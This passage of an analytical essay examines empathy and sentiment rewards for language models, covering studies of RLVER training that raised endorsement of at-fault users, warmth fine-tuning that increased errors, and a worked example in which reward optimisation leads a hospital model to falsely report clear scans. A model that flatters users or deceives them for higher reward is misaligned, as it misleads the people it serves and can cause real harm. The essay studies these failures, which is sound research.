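Wang and colleagues point to SAGE's agreement with established psychological measures. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* compared ten language models and found that their emotion scores correlated at 0.82 with ratings on the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about the quality of relationships such as that between counsellor and client. The scores correlated at 0.79 with ratings of how natural, attentive and emotionally connected the conversations were.

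These numbers are less independent than they seem. DeepSeek-V3 played the simulated users, and it also read their inner thoughts and rated 12 of the questionnaire's statements, instead of a client filling it in. It supplied the ratings behind the second correlation too. The results show that DeepSeek-V3's judgements are consistent with one another, which a simulator needs, but those judgements could still be wrong about people.

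When four different models played the users in SAGE, their rankings of the ten chatbots correlated at 0.84 to 0.94, so the rankings don't depend much on DeepSeek-V3's peculiarities. However, those chatbots had not been trained to please any of the simulators. Scoring the trained RLVER models with another company's simulator would better test whether they exploit quirks of DeepSeek-V3, though it would miss any errors the simulators share.

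In one check, the SAGE team had four human annotators read 100 moments from conversations and say whether the user's emotion score should go up or down. They agreed with the simulator 85% of the time on average, more often than they agreed with each other (79%). This is decent evidence that the simulator gets the direction of these changes right. But the annotators received the same information as the simulator, so they were judging how a scripted character ought to react, not reporting how they would feel themselves. The check also didn't cover the size of each change, which affects the reward as much as its direction.

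Wang and colleagues also expect variety among the simulated users to reduce reward hacking, because no single trick should please users who want different things. They found that the better scores didn't simply come from longer replies, which rules out one common trick.

### Users who want to hear that they are right

Variety helps only if the policy can distinguish which user it is talking to. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, tested what happens when it can't. They trained Qwen2.5-7B in RLVER's environment, with a newer model playing the users, and changed only the share of users who privately wanted validation, setting it to 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50%. The 24.6% share is RLVER's own mix, and matches the 66 characters who want to be told they are not at fault plus the 57 who want praise.

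The researchers then gave each trained model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged half of the posters to be at fault. Two language-model judges labelled a reply as an endorsement if it told the poster they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. Two people checked 150 of the replies, and where the two agreed, the judges matched them at least 96% of the time.

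Before training, the model endorsed 34% of the at-fault posters. After training without validation-seekers, it endorsed 34% to 36%. When training included validation-seekers, the rate rose by about 3 percentage points for every 10-point increase in their share, or 4 points according to the second judge.

An invented example shows why the policy would do this. Suppose validation-seekers end at 90 if the chatbot endorses them and at 20 if it challenges them, while other users end at 50 and 60. If a share s of users are validation-seekers and the policy can't identify them, the average scores are

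endorse: 50 + 40s

challenge: 60 − 40s

Endorsing everyone earns more reward once s exceeds 12.5%, even though most users would rather be challenged. In the real training conversations, a classifier predicting the user's goal from the opening message had a balanced accuracy of only 63%.

The model didn't lose its ability to tell the two groups of posters apart. The researchers separated this ability from a general readiness to endorse, using two standard measures:

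d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of not-at-fault posters the model endorses, F is the share of at-fault posters it endorses, and z converts a share into standard deviations from 50%. A higher d′ means the model distinguishes the two groups better, and a lower c means it endorses posters in both groups more readily. The original model endorsed 61% and 34%, so its d′ was about 0.69 and its c about 0.07. For a 50-point increase in validation-seekers, c fell by 0.46 and d′ rose slightly, by 0.12. With those changes, the model endorses about 79% of not-at-fault posters and 49% of at-fault posters.

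Asking for honesty made almost no difference. Some versions of the posts ended with a request to be told directly if the poster was in the wrong. Across the runs with RLVER's own mix or with 50% validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11 points with this request and 13 points without it.

The researchers also replaced the emotion score with a rating of the whole conversation by a model that was not given the user's goal. Most of the effect remained. The conversation still included the user's pleased or annoyed replies, so the ratings probably still reflected the hidden preference.

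The simulator made no mistake, because characters who wanted to be told they were right did feel better when the chatbot said so. A perfectly accurate emotion score would have had the same effect, so this isn't quite the reward hacking that Wang and colleagues had in mind.

Telling the policy what users want doesn't solve the problem either. When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model endorsed validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became more critical of other at-fault posters. This is a problem for systems that try to personalize. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, trained a 32-billion-parameter companion model to infer a user's personality during the conversation, because a reply that one person finds caring may seem intrusive to another. It is sensible to adapt the tone for this reason, but a model that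 can recognize people who want flattery can also learn to flatter only them.

Most of the evidence in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* comes from one small model, and the posters never replied to it. The team also tested published models that other groups trained for empathy. Five of the six usable ones, including RLVER models, were more likely than their base models to endorse at-fault posters who asked for honesty. For RLVER's GRPO model, the increase was only 3 to 6 points, depending on the judge. One of the team's two advance predictions about these models failed, and the models differ from their base models in many ways besides the mix of users.

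Unlike the results of Meta's experiment with heart emojis, neither these results nor RLVER's benchmark scores come from people talking to the trained chatbots.

### Does training for warmth make a model less accurate?

RLVER's checks on mathematics, coding and instructions would not reveal whether a model had become reluctant to correct people. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested for this directly in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They used GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses in a warmer style with the same content, then fine-tuned five models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewrites. The fine-tuning used no reward, so the study isolates the effect of a warm style from the effect of training for approval.

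The researchers asked each model questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. They then added statements about the user's feelings or mistaken beliefs to the same questions.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question only | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
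| The question and deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

(The abstract speaks of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than most of these averages and presumably describes the worse cases.)

As a control, the team fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than before to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone didn't seem to be the cause. Warm responses were also shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the 7.4-point difference only to 7.0. Ibrahim and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 withdrawal of a flattering GPT-4o update as a sign that the problem occurs in products people use.

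Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They fine-tuned three 8-billion-parameter models on 15,870 conversations from the same public source, using the original responses as a control. Each cell in the table gives the change in score, in points, first for the model trained on the original responses and then for the model trained on warm rewrites.

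| Test | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | −14, +2 | +1, −3 | −27, −23 |
| Common misconceptions | −9, −9 | −9, −6 | −3, −2 |
| General knowledge | −2, −6 | −5, −9 | −14, −5 |
| Honesty under pressure | −16, −8 | +32, +34 | −26, −11 |

The warm version did worse than the neutral one in only three of the twelve comparisons. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage came mainly from training on conversations unlike the test questions.

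The two studies can both be right. Training on old chat logs may make a small model worse whatever their tone, while the cold control was also run on much larger models and replaced the old responses with new ones. The dispute has little bearing on Ibrahim and colleagues' most worrying result, that the largest effects appeared when a user was sad or mistaken. The second study did test flattery, but its models already gave the flattering answer more than 93% of the time before training, so they had little room to get worse.

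Some of Shi and colleagues' results count against uniform warmth. In a second experiment, they chose 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, and trained one version of each model to be warm everywhere and another to match its tone to the topic. The uniformly warm versions' honesty scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points. The versions with a varied tone scored higher in all three cases, and one improved by 20 points.

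They also ran one reinforcement learning experiment on RLVER's base model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a reward based mainly on another model's ratings of empathy. Empathy on a counselling test rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. The mathematics score stayed at 87%, but general knowledge fell from 35% to 29% and honesty from 26% to 20%. The honesty test has only 125 questions, so that drop could be chance. With a single run and no neutral control, the experiment can't show that the empathy reward caused the declines, but it does show that a stable mathematics score doesn't mean other scores are stable too.

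*FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in 390 conversations where a user pushed for undeserved agreement and 110 where the user deserved support. Telling the models to prioritize accuracy made every one less sycophantic, but the models then failed more often to support users who deserved it, and about half of those new failures were severe. Sycophancy also increased as the conversations went on, with 94% of the failures coming after the first reply, where single-question tests would miss them.

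## Whether pleasant text can stand in for welfare

Positive text could be a useful proxy for welfare without being the same thing as welfare. The most defensible argument for it has three premises:

- Welfare consists of pleasant experience.
- People describe good experiences in more positive words than bad ones.
- Training raises the score only mildly, so the policy keeps to texts whose words still reflect someone's experience.

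Sentiment scores take almost no effort to collect, and if they correlate with welfare, selecting high-scoring texts can give a decent gain in average welfare even when many individual scores are wrong. Suppose scores and welfare are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.3. The highest-scoring 10% of texts would then have an average welfare about half a standard deviation above the mean for all texts.

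The argument also takes for granted that the text reflects the experience of the person whose welfare is at stake, which is often false.

### Whose welfare?

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to send patients their scan results. One patient has a tumour that surgery within a month will probably cure. The model could write, "The scan found a tumour, and you need surgery soon," or "Great news, your scan is completely clear!" A sentiment classifier would almost certainly score the false message higher.

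Suppose a language model falsely tells a sick patient that they are healthy. Unlike the customer reviews that a review classifier learns from, this cheerful message doesn't report anyone's experience. A pleasantness predictor trained on ETHICS would still rank the situation it describes above the patient's real one. The patient will have a much better evening after reading it, and a simulated user like RLVER's would probably show the same relief.

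No system described so far had a reward that accounted for the people affected later, such as the patient a year from now, the patient's family and anyone who stops trusting the hospital's messages.

In fiction, the interests of readers and characters can also differ. A tragedy can please its readers by making its characters miserable, but Ziegler and colleagues' labellers would have marked it down because they had to judge the characters' moods. A developer who reports that a model's stories have become happier needs to specify whose happiness they mean.

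### What theories of welfare imply

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit divided theories of welfare into hedonistic, desire and objective-list theories. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* calls this division standard but argues for a different one. Of Parfit's three kinds, only hedonistic theories match the premise that welfare is pleasant experience.

For a hedonist, welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the best-known early defender of this view, measured an experience mainly by its intensity and duration, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Suppose a hospital sends a patient a pleasant falsehood that makes the next three months better by 2 points a day, or 180 points in total. The patient misses surgery as a result and loses ten years of life at 3 points a day, or nearly 11,000 points. A hedonist should therefore want the hospital to tell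 the truth, because the pleasure of reading one message is a tiny part of the patient's welfare.

Suppose instead that the tumour is untreatable and will kill the patient suddenly and painlessly in a year, and that nobody will ever discover the lie. The patient's remaining year is more pleasant with the falsehood, so hedonism implies that the lie is better for them.

Many people find it hard to accept that pleasant text can stand in for welfare, probably for the same reason they reject Robert Nozick's experience machine. The machine would give someone any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel, and they wouldn't know that none of it was real. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because we want to do things, not just feel as if we're doing them.

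According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hedonists can best reply by admitting that the intuition is strong and explaining it by its usefulness. People who care about activities for their own sake tend to get more pleasure than those who pursue it directly. A hedonist could defend a strict habit of honesty in hospitals the same way, since patients who can trust their results do better over time. The encyclopedia's author also warns against dismissing hedonism after a quick look at the experience machine, so the premise is disputed but has not been refuted.

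On a desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires come true. The patient wants to be healthy, and the lie only makes them believe they are. It also makes health less likely by preventing the surgery. If the condition is untreatable, the lie harms a patient who wants time to settle their affairs, but may not harm one who would rather not know.

Desires can also rest on ignorance. A patient who wrongly believes that a scan was clear will want to book a holiday, not an operation, and a system that tracked the patient's choices would record the patient as satisfied. The encyclopedia gives the example of a young monk who has lived in a monastery since early childhood and chooses to stay because he doesn't know what life as a cook or gardener would be like. Informed-desire theories therefore base welfare on what people would want if they knew all the facts. An informed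 patient would want the surgery, but nobody could infer that from the uninformed patient's cheerful reply.

Objective-list theories count some things as good for people even if they bring no pleasure and satisfy no desire. Knowledge and friendship are common examples, and some philosophers add making informed choices about one's own life. If knowledge is on the list, the truth benefits the patient in both cases, though the list alone doesn't settle whether this outweighs a year of dread. Some hybrid theories count knowledge only when the person enjoys it or wants it.

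In the treatable case, telling the truth is better for the patient under all three kinds of theory, but the classifier scores the lie higher. Adopting hedonism is therefore not enough to defend the score as a proxy for welfare, and rejecting it doesn't require the experience machine. The theories disagree mainly when the lie does no later harm, which is rare in medicine.

### Do happier people write happier text?

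The premise about words has some support from studies of personal writing. In *My Sadness*, healthy participants wrote about events in their own lives and used more positive words for the good events than for the bad ones. Vine, Boyd and Pennebaker (2020), in *Natural emotion vocabularies as windows on distress and well-being*, studied essays by 1,567 students and blogs by more than 35,000 people. Those who used a wider range of positive emotion words tended to have higher well-being and better physical health. (A wide range of positive words isn't the same as a large number of them, which is closer to what a sentiment score captures.)

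Other results are less encouraging. *In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language* describes the findings on speech as inconsistent and cites a study that found no significant correlation between people's emotion words and the emotions they reported. *Beyond rating scales* reports that only 13 of 100 people used any of the words on a standard scale of feelings when asked how they were feeling.

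*Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) is the largest direct test of happiness scores. It compared more than a billion tweets from 2009 to 2015 with 1.73 million answers to Gallup's well-being survey across 1,208 US counties. Two popular methods score text by looking up words in a fixed list, and counties that scored higher on them had lower life satisfaction, with correlations of −0.21 and −0.27.

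A few common words caused much of the error. "Lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of the positive words that one list counted, and all three were more common in counties with lower well-being and lower incomes. Removing them changed that list's correlation with happiness from −0.13 to +0.13. Some supposedly negative words, such as "frustrating" and "critical", were more common in happier counties, probably because older and better-educated people used them more. The lists' scores partly reflected regional and class differences in how people write.

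Methods that learn from whole sentences or from survey answers did better than word lists. Their correlations all had the expected sign, and a model that Jaidka and colleagues trained on the counties' survey results reached correlations of 0.51 to 0.64. The 2019 review classifier also learned from whole texts, so the negative results for word lists don't apply to it directly. But it learned from shoppers' ratings of products rather than people's ratings of their own lives.

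The well-being of counties is also easier to predict than that of individuals, because individual differences average out. Among 2,321 Facebook users who answered the same survey questions, one of the word lists had a correlation of only 0.04 with well-being, and the learned methods had correlations below 0.25.

Bonner, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The assessment of psychological richness, meaning, and happiness*, found similar correlations among 2,644 Facebook users, 0.27 for happiness and 0.29 for meaning. Adding people's language to their age, gender, income and education did not significantly improve either prediction, so the correlation for happiness may mostly reflect the writers' demographics rather than how they feel. *Sensing Psychological Well-being Using Social Media Language* reports higher correlations, 0.49 to 0.54, for a broader measure of psychological well-being among 1,427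 social-media users.

The highest correlations between text and well-being come from asking people directly about their lives. In *Natural language analyzed with AI-based transformers predict traditional subjective well-being measures*, Kjell, Sikström and colleagues (2022) asked 608 people to describe in their own words how satisfied they were with their lives and how much harmony they had in them. The participants then filled in standard rating scales, and a language model predicted their ratings from their descriptions.

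| Study | Text | Correlation with survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Jaidka and colleagues, word lists | Tweets, by county | −0.27 and −0.21 |
| Jaidka and colleagues, trained on the survey | Tweets, by county | 0.51 to 0.64 |
| Jaidka and colleagues, learned methods | Facebook posts, by person | Below 0.25 |
| Bonner and colleagues | Facebook posts, by person | 0.27 (happiness) |
| Kjell and colleagues | Answers about one's own life | 0.80 and 0.85 |

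A newer approach uses a language model to code each text for many aspects of well-being. *The Human Flourishing Geographic Index* (Iacus, Jain and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 2.6 billion US tweets. People in rural counties report more mental distress in health surveys than people in urban counties, but tweets from rural counties show slightly less depression. Coding the tweets more accurately can't fix this mismatch. The researchers suggest that stigma and poorer internet access keep rural distress out of public view, and they describe their index as a measure of how readily people express something rather than how common it is.

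After adjustment for how rural a county was, tweets about depression rose with surveyed distress. So the tweets reflect both distress and people's willingness to write about their feelings. The index averages only tweets that mention the feeling in question, so someone who suffers silently doesn't lower the score.

Life satisfaction is an awkward measure for the hedonist version of the argument, which equates welfare with pleasure. A working paper from the Happier Lives Institute argues that theories equating welfare with life satisfaction are a kind of desire theory, concerned with what people want for their lives as a whole. If so, a text score could predict life satisfaction well without being a good measure of pleasure.

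A more basic problem is that all these studies concern people writing about their own lives, so a good life can lead to positive words. Training a policy changes the words without changing anyone's life, except through any effect on readers. The hospital's false message contains the words that healthy people use, but good health didn't produce them. A high correlation among honest writers is therefore very weak evidence of what happens when a model rewrites the text.

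### Comparing people and adding up their welfare

A reward model trained on people's choices has a further limit, which more choices of the same kind won't remove. In the four-option loss, take the scores of the four continuations of an opening x and add the same amount c(x) to each. The probability that the labeller picks continuation b becomes

e^(r_b + c(x)) / Σ_i e^(r_i + c(x)) = e^(r_b) / Σ_i e^(r_i)

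because e^(c(x)) appears in every term and cancels. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 fit the labeller's choices exactly as well as scores of 102, 101, 100 and 100, and c(x) can be different for every opening. The choices determine differences within a prompt but no level across prompts. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point about choices between two responses and warns against treating a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility.

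This does no harm in training, since the constant also cancels from the ideal policy. But it matters if someone reads the scores as amounts of welfare. Suppose the hospital's message to Ana scores 5 and its message to Ben scores 1. Ana isn't necessarily better off, because adding 10 to every score for Ben's messages would fit the labellers' choices equally well. If the hospital has one counsellor free, it can't tell from these scores which patient needs the visit more.

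Adding up gains and losses for a fixed group of people requires less than comparing their welfare levels. If the same patients each get one message under either of two policies, the unknown constant in each patient's score adds the same amount to both totals and doesn't affect the comparison. But a point must still represent the same amount of welfare for every patient. Suppose a new policy raises Ana's score by 2 and lowers Ben's by 1, so the total rises by 1. If each of Ben's points represents three times as much welfare as one of Ana's, total welfare has fallen.

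The loss does set a kind of unit, but as with the wedding stories, it measures how consistently people choose one outcome, not how much better that outcome is.

Other methods set the scale by hand. Iacus and colleagues code a sad tweet as −1, a mildly happy one as +0.5 and a clearly happy one as +1, and *Feeling Left Behind?* (2026) uses the same scale in a study of European regions. Two mildly happy tweets therefore cancel out one sad one, regardless of how the three writers felt.

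Economists faced the problem of measuring welfare long before reward models existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes their shift from pleasure to preferences partly to the difficulty of comparing one person's experiences with another's. Choices can be priced in money, but a rich patient may pay more than a poor one for the same relief, so money doesn't provide a common unit of welfare either.

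If the number of lives can change, total welfare also needs a zero point. The encyclopedia describes someone in permanent, terrible agony as having negative well-being, a life worse for that person than no life. A natural zero is therefore a life neither better nor worse than none. The 2019 labellers never compared a life with no life. The team also rescaled the reward to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so a score of zero meant only that a text was about as happy as GPT-2's average continuation of a novel.

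Such rescaling can change whether adding lives counts as good or bad. Suppose a raw score above zero correctly marks a life as worth living, and raw scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4. A life that scores 1 is then barely worth living, and 100 such lives add 100 to the total. After rescaling, each scores (1 − 2)/4 = −0.25, so the same 100 lives subtract 25. Both scales rank any four continuations in the same order, so we could never learn from labellers' choices which total was right.

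The GPT-2 experiment didn't need to add up welfare across lives, so its reward's inability to do so was not a defect. It would be a defect in a system that used such a reward to decide how many people should exist or whom to help first.

### Does a shared network fill the gap?

One reply is that c(x) can't be completely arbitrary, because the same network scores the responses to every prompt. If the network has learned to score clear explanations above muddled ones, it will probably give high scores to all the responses to a prompt when they are all clear.

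Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) give good evidence for this in *Poolwise*. They pooled 1,512 responses to 378 prompts, each response with a human rating of helpfulness from 0 to 4, and used each of six reward models to select the top 30%. The selected responses averaged 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible one.

The next step was to subtract from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt, which removed the prompt's level. This kept the order of the responses within every prompt, but the average rating of the selected set fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points, so the levels had carried useful information. The largest fall was for a model trained only on choices between pairs of responses.

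This doesn't contradict the algebra. Other levels would have fitted the labellers' choices equally well, so the choices can't have singled out the levels the network learned. Those levels came from how the network generalizes, which depends on its design, starting parameters and training procedure. Generalization works here because the features that make one answer more helpful than another probably also distinguish prompts with good answers from prompts with bad ones. The same might be true of welfare, but if it weren't, the labellers' choices wouldn't reveal the error.

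Score levels can also be misleading. In a related dataset, average human ratings barely differed between prompts, but differences between prompts accounted for an estimated 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores. For five of the six models, a score cut-off that kept 30% of one set of responses kept 46% to 60% of those in the related dataset.

A reward model can learn the levels if its training data includes each prompt's average rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models to match these averages as well as the rating differences between responses to the same prompt. These models selected better responses than models trained on the differences alone, by about 0.12 points for the larger of two sizes. The model trained without the averages was slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt (76.1% against 75.3%), so choosing by the usual accuracy test would have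 meant picking the model that selected worse responses.

Labellers could also compare responses to *different* prompts, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends because it can make the comparisons more informative. Comparing Ana's situation with Ben's would help determine the difference between their two constants. With enough comparisons to connect everyone, only one unknown constant would remain for the whole population. That would be enough to rank people by how well off labellers think they are, but the scale would still have no zero point.

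Asking people for absolute ratings could provide a zero point if the scale marked where a life stops being worth living. But people would also use the scale inconsistently, which is the problem that led Ziegler and colleagues to ask for choices instead.

### Which premise each repair mends

Better predictors strengthen the case that people's words can indicate their welfare. Across US counties, a change of method raised the correlation between the two from −0.27 to 0.64. Predicting the welfare of individuals remains hard, even with far more data than their words.

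In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four language models survey answers from people in 64 countries about their income, health, values and other topics. They then asked the models to predict each person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. The models were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for a simple regression.

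The regression had an advantage because it was fitted to other people's answers to the same survey, and newer models might do better than these four, which included GPT-4o mini. But the errors were largest among people who rated their lives at 4 or below, and these are the people it is most important for a welfare measure to identify. Even a perfect prediction of the patient's mood this evening would still give the false scan result a higher score.

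When the affected person is asked, the text describes the right person's experience, and the words are better evidence of that experience. The correlations of 0.80 and 0.85 that Kjell and colleagues found are about as high as those between the same people's ratings on two occasions, so text can be an excellent measure when the affected person answers the right question.

A person's answer can mislead if they lack relevant information, though, as when the deceived patient sincerely reports feeling fine. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) treats a person's choice as evidence, limited by their attention, of the judgement they would reach after taking in all the relevant information. That is close to the informed-desire theory, and it suggests that the hospital should ask once the patient knows the diagnosis, and perhaps again a year later. Nobody can ask a fictional character, a patient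 who has died or a person not yet born. If the answers become a reward, the system can also increase its reward by influencing them, as Meta's chatbot gained hearts by saying goodbye.

Using several measures makes the argument less dependent on hedonism. The hospital could score the patient's mood, whether their wishes come true, and whether they accurately understand their illness. With enough weight on accuracy, the truthful message would score highest.

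Single measures of welfare miss a lot. Bonner and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.19 between how happy people said their lives were and how interesting and varied they said their lives were. *Two Americas of Well-Being* (2025) found that happiness and life satisfaction in tweets follow different patterns in rural and urban areas. But a reward has to combine the measures into one number, and choosing the weights means deciding how much pleasure a given amount of knowledge is worth. The problem of a common unit arises again here, this time within one person. If every measure comes from what people write, all of them are also limited by the difference between what people feel and what they express.

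The hospital could avoid some of this by making accuracy a requirement that cheerfulness can't offset. It would need to check accuracy separately against the scan, since no one can tell from the message alone whether it is true.

Limiting optimization supports only the premise that training is mild. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that stopping early can preserve a real gain, but only if training produces one initially.

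When a hospital uses a language model to send patients their scan results, the best amount of training on a sentiment score may be none. Suppose the base model wrongly reports a clear scan in 5% of its messages to patients with tumours, and the classifier's log odds of positive sentiment are +4 for those messages and −2 for truthful ones. If the log odds are the reward and the penalty for diverging from the base model has weight β = 2, the optimal policy wrongly reports a clear scan to 51% of these patients. That policy diverges from the base model by less than 1 nat, well within the 8 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed in their classifier experiment. Raising β to 6 lowers the share to about 13%, which is still more than twice the base model's.
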